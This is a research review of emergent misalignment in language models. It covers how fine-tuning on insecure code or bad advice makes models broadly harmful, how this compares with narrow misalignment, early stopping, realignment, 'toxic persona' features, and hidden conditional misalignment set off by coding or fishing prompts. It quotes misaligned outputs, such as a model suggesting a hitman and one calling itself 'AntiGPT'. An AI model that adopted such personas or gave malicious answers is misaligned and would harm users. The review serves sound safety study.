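where Δθ⊥ is the part of the weight change at right angles to the alignment direction and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 on four ordinary tasks, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data. The penalty reduced unsafe answers from 35.5 to 6.9 percent on average, without lowering average performance on the tasks.

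Penalising movement at right angles to the alignment direction made the model safer, but penalising movement along it did not. Nearly all directions in weight space are at right angles to the alignment direction, so the first penalty probably also keeps the weights close to where they started, which may account for some of the benefit.

The developers add the penalty, which pulls the model back toward the safe region. Without it, training on the task loss did not keep the model safe, even though the model stayed safe under large random changes to its weights.

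Chen and colleagues tried to widen the basin by adding random noise to the weights at every step of pretraining. A small GPT-2 model trained this way forgot less during later fine-tuning. Its loss on general web text rose by 0.40, compared with 0.55 for a model trained normally. The noise protects whatever a model has learned, so it might make harmful behaviour more durable too.

The choice of fine-tuning data matters even when none of it is harmful. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a set of 15,000 harmless instructions with answers. They chose the examples by gradient size, a rough measure of how strongly each example would change the weights.

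Training on the examples with the largest gradients lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's VISAGE score from 78.5 to 48.8 and raised its attack success rate from 2 to 18 percent. With mid-sized gradients, the score fell only to 65.5 and the rate rose to 6 percent. Random examples gave results between these two, and the order was the same for Llama 3.1 8B. Examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety even better, but the model learned slightly less about its tasks from them. The researchers connect the loss of safety to "elasticity", a proposed tendency of fine-tuned models to revert towards their pretrained behaviour.

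VISAGE scores from different papers are hard to compare. Peng and colleagues average over three directions and a fixed range of distances, while Bach and colleagues use 100 directions and adjust the range for each model. Bach and colleagues also say the score measures the basin's volume, but the formula, with its cut-off at 100, can give a narrower basin a higher score.

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, describes an attempt to restore safety after fine-tuning had weakened it. Fine-tuning on Dolly raised Qwen 2.5 7B's rate of harmful answers from zero to 24.7 percent. The researchers then changed the weights to raise the loss on harmful text while keeping the loss on the original task nearly constant. The rate fell to 1.5 percent, and the VISAGE score was 56, compared with 21 without the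 repair.

The repair protected models better against some attacks than others. When the attacker supplied the first four tokens of the answer, the repaired Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 63 percent of requests, down from 78 percent before the repair but above the original model's 47 percent.

The 2025 study also plotted an actual loss around Llama 3 8B. After fine-tuning, the shape of the loss on harmful text had changed by 1.5 percent, compared with 20 percent for general text. The researchers infer that the model's safety mechanisms survive fine-tuning but become less influential. However, fine-tuning lowered a different loss, so the plot doesn't show whether the fine-tuned weights were at a minimum.

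### The same measurement around a harmful model

*HarmRLVR* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) reportedly found a plateau of high harm scores around a model made harmful by reinforcement learning. This would be the harmful counterpart of a safety basin, but it is relevant only to the perturbation test.

A study can easily produce a plateau like this by accident. If it counts every answer without a refusal phrase as harmful, a harmful model keeps its high score even after noise has made its text incoherent. The judge therefore has to distinguish harmful answers from incoherent ones.

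Even a real plateau could be easy to leave. Corrective training could move the weights much further than the noise does, in the direction that restores refusals, just as harmful fine-tuning moves an aligned model out of a wide safety basin.

The curve plots behaviour rather than training loss, so a plateau also doesn't show that training would push a model back after a disturbance. Chen and colleagues accept that the models they studied are not at a strict minimum of the loss. The loss still falls in some directions, and further training can find them, but a random direction is almost never one of them. The same could be true of a harmful model in the middle of a wide plateau.

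## Whether broad misalignment is an easier solution than narrow misalignment

Random changes to a model's weights can't show which weights training tends to produce. Emergent misalignment is better evidence, because a model trained on data with one kind of harm goes on to show many kinds.

### Insecure code and its controls

Jan Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their study in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic programming tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. According to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, a Spanish news report, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. Its answers to questions unrelated to code were misaligned about 20 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for the original model. In one example,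 a misaligned model suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband.

Owain Evans, who co-wrote the study, describes the controls in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*. Training on secure code produced no misalignment. Training on insecure code produced almost none if the user had asked for insecure code and given a reason, so flawed code is not enough to cause the effect. It seems to matter that the assistant is harming a user who doesn't know about the flaws.

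The 20 percent figure comes from eight questions that the researchers selected because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6 percent on the researchers' 48 preregistered questions. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, 7.5 percent of the answers to the eight questions were misaligned, compared with 0.2 percent after training on secure code. The gap in alignment scores was widest when they asked the model for its wish (66 against 98) and narrowest for the question about the husband (91 against 94).

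The insecure-code model still refused 98.1 percent of the harmful requests in a standard test, compared with 99.0 percent for the original model. Rao and colleagues also found no strong sign of misalignment on that test in a Qwen model they had trained on risky financial advice. A model can therefore give harmful answers to innocent questions while refusing harmful requests almost as often as before, so a "safety basin" measured by refusals could contain such a model.

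### Forcing a model to learn only the narrow task

The *Nature* study did not determine how the behaviour spreads from one task to others, according to Nature Asia (2026). A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine (a *narrow solution*) or to behave badly on any subject (a *general solution*). *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) compares the two and concludes that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. In a pre-registered survey, experts failed to predict that models would generalise so broadly.

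An earlier research update from the same team, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes how they obtained a narrow solution. They first fine-tuned a chat model in the ordinary way on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't remove the general misalignment while preserving the bad medical advice. When a sixth of the data was bad medical advice, the model still became generally misaligned. General misalignment fell to zero only when the ratio of bad to good advice was 1 to 12, but at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 percent of the time.

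The researchers therefore added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other subjects. They measured the change by the *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities p and q that two models give to each possible next token y:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) · log(p(y)/q(y)).

It is zero when the models agree exactly and grows as they diverge. If only two tokens are possible and the original model gives them 90 and 10 percent, while the fine-tuned model gives each 50 percent, the divergence is 0.37. The full loss was

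L = L(bad medical advice) + β · KL(other subjects),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. For the second term, GPT-4o rewrote each medical example as a parallel one about another subject, such as finance, with both a good and a bad answer. This worked. The best models gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

A weak penalty could merely hide the general solution. Let g be the strength of a model's general misalignment, and suppose the loss on the medical data is (g − 1)² and the penalty is βg². The total is lowest at g = 1/(1 + β). With β = 9, g is 0.1, which might be too faint to show up in the model's answers, but multiplying the learned change by ten would restore it to full strength. In practice, Soligo and colleagues found that some models trained with a weak penalty seemed to have no general misalignment until the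 researchers scaled up the weight changes. With stronger penalties, scaling up did not reveal any, and the researchers used those models as the narrow solutions in their comparisons.

### Fit, size and robustness

The team did not retrain the whole model. In one setup they trained a single steering vector, which they added to the activations at layer 24 of 48. In two others they trained a *LoRA adapter*, which keeps a layer's weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

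W + s·BA,

where s is a scaling factor. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. A rank-1 adapter, in which B is a single column and A a single row, has only 10,000. The team used adapters of rank 1 and rank 32. Their comparisons therefore cover a thin slice of weight space, and a setting that looks like a minimum within the slice may have a way down outside it.

To compare how efficiently the two solutions fit the bad medical advice, they scaled each solution's learned change by a range of factors and measured the loss. In every setup, the general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one, typically with a smaller change.

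The lower loss is partly a consequence of the design. Ordinary training minimises only the loss on the medical data, whereas penalised training trades some of that fit for a smaller KL divergence. If both runs reach their optimum, the penalised one cannot have the lower loss on that data. The size of the change is more informative, because the procedure does not guarantee that the general solution will need a smaller change.

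For robustness, they replaced part of the learned change x with random noise y at right angles to it:

x′ = √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y.

At ε = 0.6, for example, the result contains 0.8 of x and 0.6 of y. In all three setups, the narrow solution's loss rose faster with noise than the broad solution's. This is close to the perturbation test, but it measures how well the model still fits the harmful data, not how harmful its answers remain. It also adds noise only to the adapter or steering vector, not to the rest of the model.

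Soligo and colleagues also report that the general direction affects the model's output on pretraining text more than the narrow one does. In a research update, they compared each solution's answers with the original chat model's and found that the KL divergence was about twice as large for the general solution, on both medical and general questions. The difference on general questions is expected, because the penalty limited how far the narrow solution could change the model's answers there. The difference on medical questions may mean that the model already had a direction for misalignment with an unusually large effect on its output. That would help explain why fine-tuning finds this direction so readily, but this evidence meets none of the four tests for a basin.

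### Removing the penalty

The team then took narrow solutions, removed the KL penalty and continued training on the bad medical advice. Both the steering vector and the LoRA adapters moved to the general solution. When the team added the penalty to a model that had already learned the general solution, the model eventually became narrow.

The narrow solution is therefore not a stable minimum of the ordinary loss. In the example above, removing the penalty leaves only (g − 1)², and training moves g from near zero to 1. Of these results, this one comes closest to the return test, because general harm is absent at first and appears after training resumes.

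But the harmless control, the original chat model, also becomes generally misaligned when it trains on bad medical advice, so the pull toward general misalignment comes from the data. If neutral data replaced the medical data in the example, the term (g − 1)² would disappear and nothing would keep g at 1.

A commenter on the update asked whether a low-loss path connects the narrow and general solutions or a barrier separates them. The reversion suggests there is no high barrier going from narrow to general, because ordinary training crossed whatever was there. In the opposite direction, the loss must rise because the narrow solution fits the data less well, so that rise does not meet the barrier test.

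These experiments support the claim that, among weights that fit harmful data, training favours those that make a model harmful everywhere over those that make it harmful in only one subject. They give no reason to expect training on good data to favour harmful weights over harmless ones.

### Why the general solution might fit better

Surprisingly, a broadly misaligned model fits bad medical advice better than a narrowly misaligned one. In a comment on the update, Turner suggested that this may be because the narrow model has to identify whether each question is medical before it gives bad advice. If it sometimes mistakes a medical question for a non-medical one, it gives the bad answer a tiny probability, which greatly increases the loss.

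Suppose that a general model gives each token of the bad advice a probability of 50 percent, for a loss of 0.69. A narrow model gives 60 percent when it recognises the question as medical, which it does 95 percent of the time, and 0.1 percent when it doesn't. Its average probability is higher, at 57 percent, but its loss is also higher:

0.95 × 0.51 + 0.05 × 6.91 ≈ 0.83.

Another commenter doubted that models would make this mistake often, because they easily recognise medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical. Doing so would not lead a model to say it wants to invite Hitler to dinner.

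A third commenter noted that GPT-4o wrote the bad advice in the team's data under a short system prompt asking for subtle misalignment. The commenter suggested that learning to behave as that prompt describes may be simpler than learning to do so only when the subject is medicine. In this commenter's experience, models need less training to change their overall manner than to learn an arbitrary condition, such as answering well only when given a password. Turner presented his own account as an intuition and said the team still had to explain why the general solution is more stable.

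### One general solution or several

If every harmful dataset led to the same general solution, a single harmful region would be a natural explanation. Soligo and colleagues report that models fine-tuned on different datasets converge on the same direction in activation space. They compare directions by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In their earlier work, most similarities were above 0.8.

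*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that different harmful datasets produce similar directions only when the datasets have a similar format. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, while those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. In a Qwen model, the similarity between the directions from bad medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code was only 0.46.

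They also tried removing these directions from the activations of the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Without intervention, 4.5 percent of its answers were misaligned. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.3 percent, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3 percent. Removing an irrelevant direction should have made little difference, so the two kinds of training probably affect the model in different ways. These are directions in activation space, though, and models with different directions could still be connected by a low-loss path in weight space.

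The general solution is also more harmful on some prompts than on others. Li and colleagues tested models on 822 prompts from real users and measured, before any fine-tuning, how similar the model's activations for each prompt were to its activations for the training data. The more similar a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure somewhat overstates how well the method predicts harm, because the researchers averaged the harm scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that gave the best result. For the advice datasets, but not for insecure code, the closest prompts also tended to be the most open-ended, which gives a model more opportunity to say something harmful.

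In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Yuchen Zhang and colleagues likewise found that activations from before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50 percent of the variation in alignment scores between questions. "Narrow" and "general" are therefore probably better seen as the ends of a range. Li and colleagues also reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5 percent by changing only the format of the training examples.

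### How often it happens

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest of these studies, with more than a million responses. They trained 12 open models, from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and repeated the training with a second random seed. Their test had 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Each model completed every sentence three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned.

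They also trained each model on secure code and counted only the difference between the two scores. This is sensible because fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model somewhat less aligned. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that training on the most upvoted answers from a chemistry forum caused some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted answers caused more.

Only two of the 12 models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds after training on insecure code. Three others did with one seed, and seven did with neither. The table lists the five models that became significantly more misaligned with at least one seed. Its last two columns, discussed below, cover only the runs with significant misalignment.

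| Model | Drop in score, first seed | Drop in score, second seed | Last safe step, of 40 | Share of task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 | 8 and 8 | 93% and 100% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 | 24 and 12 | 97% and 75% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 | 28 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 base, 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 | 36 | 98.5% |
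| Qwen3 base, 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 | 32 | 100% |

The difference between seeds is smaller than the significance labels suggest, since Llama's first run had p = 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Still, the size of the drop varied a good deal between runs that differed only in their random seed, so the model and the data do not fully determine how misaligned the result will be.

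Larger models tended to be more affected. The correlation with size was 0.67 across 13 models, including GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest a threshold at about 200 billion parameters, but they acknowledge that the two most affected models could account for the correlation.

Other studies have found the effect well below that threshold. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that Betley and colleagues saw some of their strongest results in a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters. Li and colleagues trained four models of 27 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code, and the models' answers to ordinary user prompts averaged 28 on a harm scale from 0 to 100. These studies measure different things. Li and colleagues did not subtract the score of a model trained on secure code, and they used prompts from real conversations instead of unfinished sentences.

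The choice of training data matters even more. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became significantly misaligned on the same test. They attribute this to medical advice being closer than code to questions about harm and safety. Some of the misalignment they measured may therefore be the narrow behaviour itself, appearing in answers to test questions on similar subjects.

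### Stopping early

Schreiber and Goldstein claim that models learn the narrow task first and become generally misaligned only if training continues. They saved each model every few steps and looked for the last checkpoint at which training on insecure code had not made it significantly more misaligned than training on secure code had. By that checkpoint, the models had learned an average of 93 percent of the task, measured by how insecure their code was. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, a developer could have stopped at a safe checkpoint with at least 90 percent of the task learned.

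"Late" here means late relative to learning the task. DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned soon after step 8 of 40, but by then it had already learned nearly everything about writing insecure code. A checkpoint counts as safe if the difference is too small to detect in 720 completions per model, so it may already be somewhat misaligned.

Adversarial prompts gave mixed results for the early-stopped models. The DeepSeek model did about as badly as the version trained on secure code, which suggests that it had learned little general misalignment. The Qwen model behaved much like its fully trained version. It may be like the models trained with a weak KL penalty, in which general misalignment was present but too faint to notice.

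Early stopping failed to prevent misalignment in models trained on medical advice. Misalignment appeared after the models had learned 39 percent of the task on average, and no model could learn 90 percent without becoming misaligned. Early stopping worked better against a side effect, a loss of truthfulness on a standard set of questions. Seven of the 12 medical models had this side effect, and in four of the six cases the researchers analysed, stopping early avoided it while the model still learned at least 90 percent of the task.

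OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so the researchers lowered the learning rate for that model to 3 percent of the default. The gap in alignment between secure and insecure training fell from 2.38 to 0.56 points, and the model kept 97.7 percent of its performance on the task.

These results conflict less with Soligo and colleagues' than the two titles suggest. For medical advice, both teams found it very hard for a model to learn the task without becoming generally misaligned. For insecure code, Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment was usually narrow before it became general, and the later change resembles what happened when Soligo and colleagues removed the KL penalty. Training can end at the general solution even if it reaches the narrow one first. The results do conflict if "easier" means quicker to learn, because the narrow behaviour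 usually came first for insecure code.

### Searching for a better-aligned minimum

In their runs on risky financial advice, Zhang and colleagues tried learning rates that fell smoothly, restarted, or rose and fell in cycles, hoping that some run would settle in a minimum with less general misalignment. They compared pairs of runs in which one had both a lower loss and a better alignment score than the other, and recorded the largest gap in alignment.

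The largest gap was 16 to 17 points out of 100 with 24 test questions, but between 1.5 and 4.1 points with 200 or more. A real difference between minima should have persisted with more questions, so the large gap was probably noise.

The search could easily have missed a narrow solution. Changing the schedule alters how the weights move but not the loss, and Soligo and colleagues obtained their best narrow models by changing the loss. They also produced narrow models by training repeatedly on a handful of examples, but those gave bad medical advice much less often. The measure also counts a run only if it is both better aligned and a better fit to the data, so it would have excluded the models trained with a KL penalty, which fit slightly worse.

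Studies still disagree about how closely alignment tracks training progress. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports correlations between training loss and alignment of 0.51 on 200 general questions and 0.84 on 320 questions about harmful subjects. Schreiber and Goldstein found almost no relation between progress on the coding task and alignment, with an average correlation of 0.07.

Apart from the different datasets, the likely reason is that loss and skill are different measures of progress. Probabilities can change while the most likely answer stays the same, as with refusals under random noise. A model could therefore seem to have finished learning when judged by skill, while its loss was still falling. Training past that point would count as overtraining by skill but not by loss. If a developer stopped at a safe checkpoint and later resumed training on the same insecure code, the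 loss would keep falling and the model would probably become misaligned.

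## Training a misaligned model back

A model in a deep harmful basin should be hard to correct. Realignment (further training meant to remove the misalignment) would need a lot of data, stall, or leave some harmful behavior in place, and the behavior it did remove would return once the corrective data were removed. Realignment experiments are the most direct evidence on whether such a basin exists, because they change the weights as a developer would.

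Quick success is more informative than failure. If a short training run makes a harmful model harmless, then training on that data met no high barrier. Slow realignment could mean there is a basin, but it could also mean the learning rate was low or the data had little to do with the harmful behaviour.

### The misaligned persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied how models become misaligned and how to reverse the misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong answers in eight other fields, from health to car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and none of the matching sets of correct answers did.

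Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini when a grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than a written example. The researchers concluded that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. In the reasoning it wrote before answering, o3-mini sometimes adopted a "bad boy persona" or called itself "AntiGPT".

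To find this representation, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that approximates each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each direction d is a *feature*, and the number a in front of it is the feature's activity, which is zero for nearly all features at any moment. The dictionary had 2.1 million features. The researchers trained the autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data because they expected the important concepts to form during pretraining.

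They then measured each feature's average activity on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, steered GPT-4o with each one, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The most effective of these responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the research, includes examples from a Nazi war criminal and a fictional villain. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine involve sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice.

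Adding the toxic persona direction to the activations made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the activations of misaligned models reduced their misalignment. According to OpenAI, this removed almost all the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code, but less from the one trained on bad legal information. Steering towards the feature also increased some kinds of harm more than others. It produced more illegal recommendations, for example, but not more factual errors. "The misaligned persona" is therefore a convenient name for several features that tend to become active together.

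The change in this one feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, but this is less impressive because the researchers had used nine of the same misaligned models to select the features. More surprisingly, the feature's activity rose substantially when only 5 percent of the training data were bad, even though the models still scored zero for misalignment. Mild misalignment appeared at 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code.

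Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining, some of them malicious. Strengthening a character who would give bad advice makes the bad advice in the training data more probable, which lowers the loss. It also strengthens the character's other habits. If this is right, fine-tuning on bad data mostly strengthens something already in the model, and further training could weaken it again.

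### How few examples it takes

The realignment experiment started with the GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. After 35 steps of further training on secure code, 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous answer. OpenAI's paper gives the amount of secure code as 120 examples in one place and 200 in another, and its summary gives 30 steps, or 120 examples. Even 200 is less than 4 percent of the number of insecure examples.

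That comparison may exaggerate how easy realignment is, because the harmful dataset had 6,000 examples but fewer may have been enough to misalign the model.

Correct health advice worked nearly as well as secure code, leaving 0.5 percent of answers misaligned after 35 steps. But at the end of realignment, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The researchers suggest that data from another field may mainly suppress the broad misalignment, while data from the same field may be more effective at undoing the original training. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misaligned behaviour became less common, though some had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

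Wang and colleagues say that their results apply only to this type of emergent misalignment, and that light fine-tuning may not fix every misaligned behaviour. Their models had become harmful through brief fine-tuning on a narrow dataset. Harmful behaviour that developed over a long period of reinforcement learning might be harder to remove.

A smaller project used correct data even less related to the harmful training. In *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues misaligned Llama 3.1 8B with dangerous medical advice, then trained it on 1,600 questions and answers based on optimistic essays about AI. They report that this returned the model to its original level of alignment. However, they tested it with a system prompt telling it it was "an uncensored AI", so its original level may have differed from an ordinary assistant's.

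Refusals can also return quickly. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) is about models that had lost their refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data. Ten safety examples restored refusals after 100 harmless examples had weakened them, and 50 safety examples were enough after 5,000 harmless ones. Starting the model's answer with a fixed phrase restored some refusals without further training. Since the phrase contains no information about safety, the model must still have been able to refuse. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) describes a method that restores refusals with a single safe example, whether the model was trained on hundreds or thousands of harmful ones. Losing refusals is different from giving malicious answers to innocent questions, but we wouldn't expect models in a deep basin to recover this quickly.

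In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misaligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B learned from the outputs of an aligned teacher model. Alignment passed from teacher to student more completely than misalignment did in the reverse experiment. One proposed reason is that both models had already received extensive safety training. If so, the easier transfer was the one that returned them to their earlier behaviour.

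### Repeated cycles

Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. One series of runs trained on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. Another series started with the safe answers, switched to the risky ones, and then returned to the safe ones. The researchers trained LoRA adapters of rank 1 and rank 32, and tested the models on eight ordinary questions, with 50 answers to each.

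Misalignment dropped sharply after only 40 safe examples, and the model stayed aligned even after more training on the risky answers. At first, these results suggested that realignment was almost immediate and that one round of it gave the model lasting protection.

The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the protection disappeared and they could misalign the realigned model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

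According to the abstract, rapid realignment "largely" disappeared after this control. But the discussion of the matched data is mostly about the model becoming misaligned again, and it doesn't give the number of safe examples then needed for realignment. The control therefore shows that the first result was unreliable, but not how much slower realignment really is. A similar problem could affect OpenAI's experiment with health advice, since health advice differs from code in much more than correctness.

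The effect of answer length matters less for whether a stable harmful basin exists. If training on long, safe answers quickly moved the model away from its harmful behaviour, then the weights were not stuck in such a basin under that training, regardless of which feature of the answers caused the change.

Rao and colleagues also looked for a sudden change in the adapter's weights when the model became misaligned, since earlier work by Turner and others had reported one. Let v(t) be the adapter's weights at step t. The researchers calculated the cosine similarity between

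v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t).

The similarity is −1 if the weights keep moving in a straight line, 0 if they turn through a right angle, and 1 if they go back the way they came. For example, if an adapter's two weights move from (0, 0) to (1, 0), the similarity is −1 when they continue to (2, 0) and 0 when they turn to (1, 1).

In the first phase, a spike appeared near step 200, but it didn't correspond to a change in misalignment. Later phases had many peaks and troughs, which grew larger from one phase to the next whether the model was becoming better or worse aligned. The experiment therefore gives no sign that the weights cross a border into a harmful region when behaviour changes. A border could still exist, since a path can cross from one basin to another without turning.

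The paper doesn't compare the speed of the first and second rounds of misalignment. Its design could, however, test whether earlier misalignment changes the effect of later training. A model after the third phase of the risky-safe-risky runs and a model after the second phase of the safe-risky-safe runs have both just trained on safe and then risky answers, but only the first was misaligned beforehand. The paper doesn't report a comparison of the two.

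Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, measured whether repetition makes a difference. They trained models on one kind of data for varying lengths of time, then in the opposite direction, and then on the first kind again. For a fair comparison, they began the last stage from checkpoints where the models' scores were close to the original baseline.

Models that trained longer in the first stage changed faster in the last stage. This pattern held for emergent misalignment, so a realigned model could become misaligned again after only a few steps on bad data. The earlier misalignment had a lasting effect on the model that wasn't visible in its score.

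The same effect appeared when the first stage taught models to give safe answers, write positive film reviews or write negative ones. The models were quicker to relearn whatever they had learned before, harmful or not. The final stage always reintroduced the original kind of data, whereas a harmful basin would have to bring the harm back during training that doesn't reward it.

### What remains under a coding prompt

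A realigned model can also keep some harmful behaviour that ordinary tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. They tested the resulting models on the standard eight questions, with and without a system prompt telling them to fill in a template and format their answers as Python strings. The prompt contained no harmful request, but it resembled the coding tasks in the insecure data.

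After training on 10,000 benign examples, the models gave almost no misaligned answers without the coding prompt. With the prompt, 0.41 percent of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the same prompt. The researchers tested three models, trained with different random seeds, and took 100 answers to each of eight questions, so 0.41 percent is only about ten answers in 2,400, all from two of the questions. The effect is small, but the researchers found consistent results with another set of benign data and with DeepSeek-V3.1.

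Much more misalignment remained when the insecure code and the benign conversations were in the same dataset. When 20 percent of the dataset was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time under the coding prompt. Without the prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4 percent, even in mixtures with 90 percent insecure code.

Comparing these two experiments helps distinguish a force that restores misalignment from training that merely leaves it in place. In the mixed dataset, the insecure examples are still part of the loss, so training keeps reinforcing the behaviour in coding contexts while the benign examples suppress it elsewhere. In the sequential experiment, the second stage contains no insecure examples. Misalignment under the coding prompt then fell as the amount of benign data increased, which would be unexpected if training were still pulling the model back towards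 harm.

The misalignment that persists under the coding template is better explained by a lack of relevant training than by a stable basin. Ordinary conversations contain few prompts that look like the template, so training on them does little to change the model's answers to it. Suppose each batch of benign data removes 1 percent of the remaining misalignment in ordinary conversations, but only 0.1 percent under the coding prompt. After 500 batches, less than 1 percent of the original misalignment would remain in ordinary conversations, compared with 61 percent under the coding prompt. This difference would arise without a stable basin, and a few benign examples in the coding format might remove the remaining misalignment.

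Someone could check this by training on such examples until the residue disappears, then training on ordinary benign conversations again. If the residue returned, there would be a restoring force after all.

The conditions that trigger misalignment can be quite specific. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, 8.7 percent of the model's answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, compared with none for a user who was bored on a road trip.

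The team also repeated the original control in which users had a legitimate reason for requesting insecure code. GPT-4.1 seemed aligned on the standard questions after this training, but 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class, as the training examples might have done. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3 percent. Aligned answers to the standard questions are therefore weak evidence that prevention or realignment has fully worked.

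### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models are "elastic", meaning that further fine-tuning tends to move them back towards what they learned in pretraining.

Ji and colleagues base their argument on the link between prediction and compression. A good compression scheme encodes text with probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so likely text gets short codes. Lowering the training loss is therefore equivalent to compressing the training data better. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so it does best overall by prioritizing the largest dataset.

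Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data and D₃ a small amount of new data. Ji and colleagues derive that, as D₃ grows, the model's compression of D₂ changes about k times as fast as its compression of D₁, where

k = |D₁| / |D₂|.

With 10 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 10 million of alignment data, the ratio k would be one million. The paper compares the two datasets to springs joined end to end, with the alignment data as the weak spring and the pretraining data as the stiff one. The same force stretches the weak spring much further, so a small disturbance can undo alignment while hardly affecting what the model learned in pretraining.

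The derivation is a weak guide to actual fine-tuning. It treats the model as an ideal compressor of all three datasets together, but fine-tuning starts from existing weights and usually lowers the loss on the new data alone. The paper also defines its normalised compression rate as a constant minus the ordinary rate, so a rise should mean better compression, but the researchers interpret a rise as worse compression. The case for elasticity therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

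In the first experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models in three equal stages and saved a checkpoint after each. They then trained forward, using a later checkpoint's answers to train an earlier one, and backward, using an earlier checkpoint's answers to train a later one. The loss was lower for backward training in all 27 comparisons. For Llama 2 7B on a general instruction dataset, for example, it was 0.159 when training backward from the second checkpoint to the first and 0.202 when training forward.

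Some differences were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327. The comparison also doesn't control for how predictable the answers are. If an earlier checkpoint writes more predictable text, any model trained on that text can reach a lower loss, even if nothing pulls it back.

The second experiment tested what the researchers call *rebound*. They trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive examples, then on up to 2,000 negative ones. The positive examples were favourable film reviews in one task and safe answers in the other. Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores dropped faster during the negative training and ended lower. Scores dropped fastest at the beginning and then levelled off. Rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

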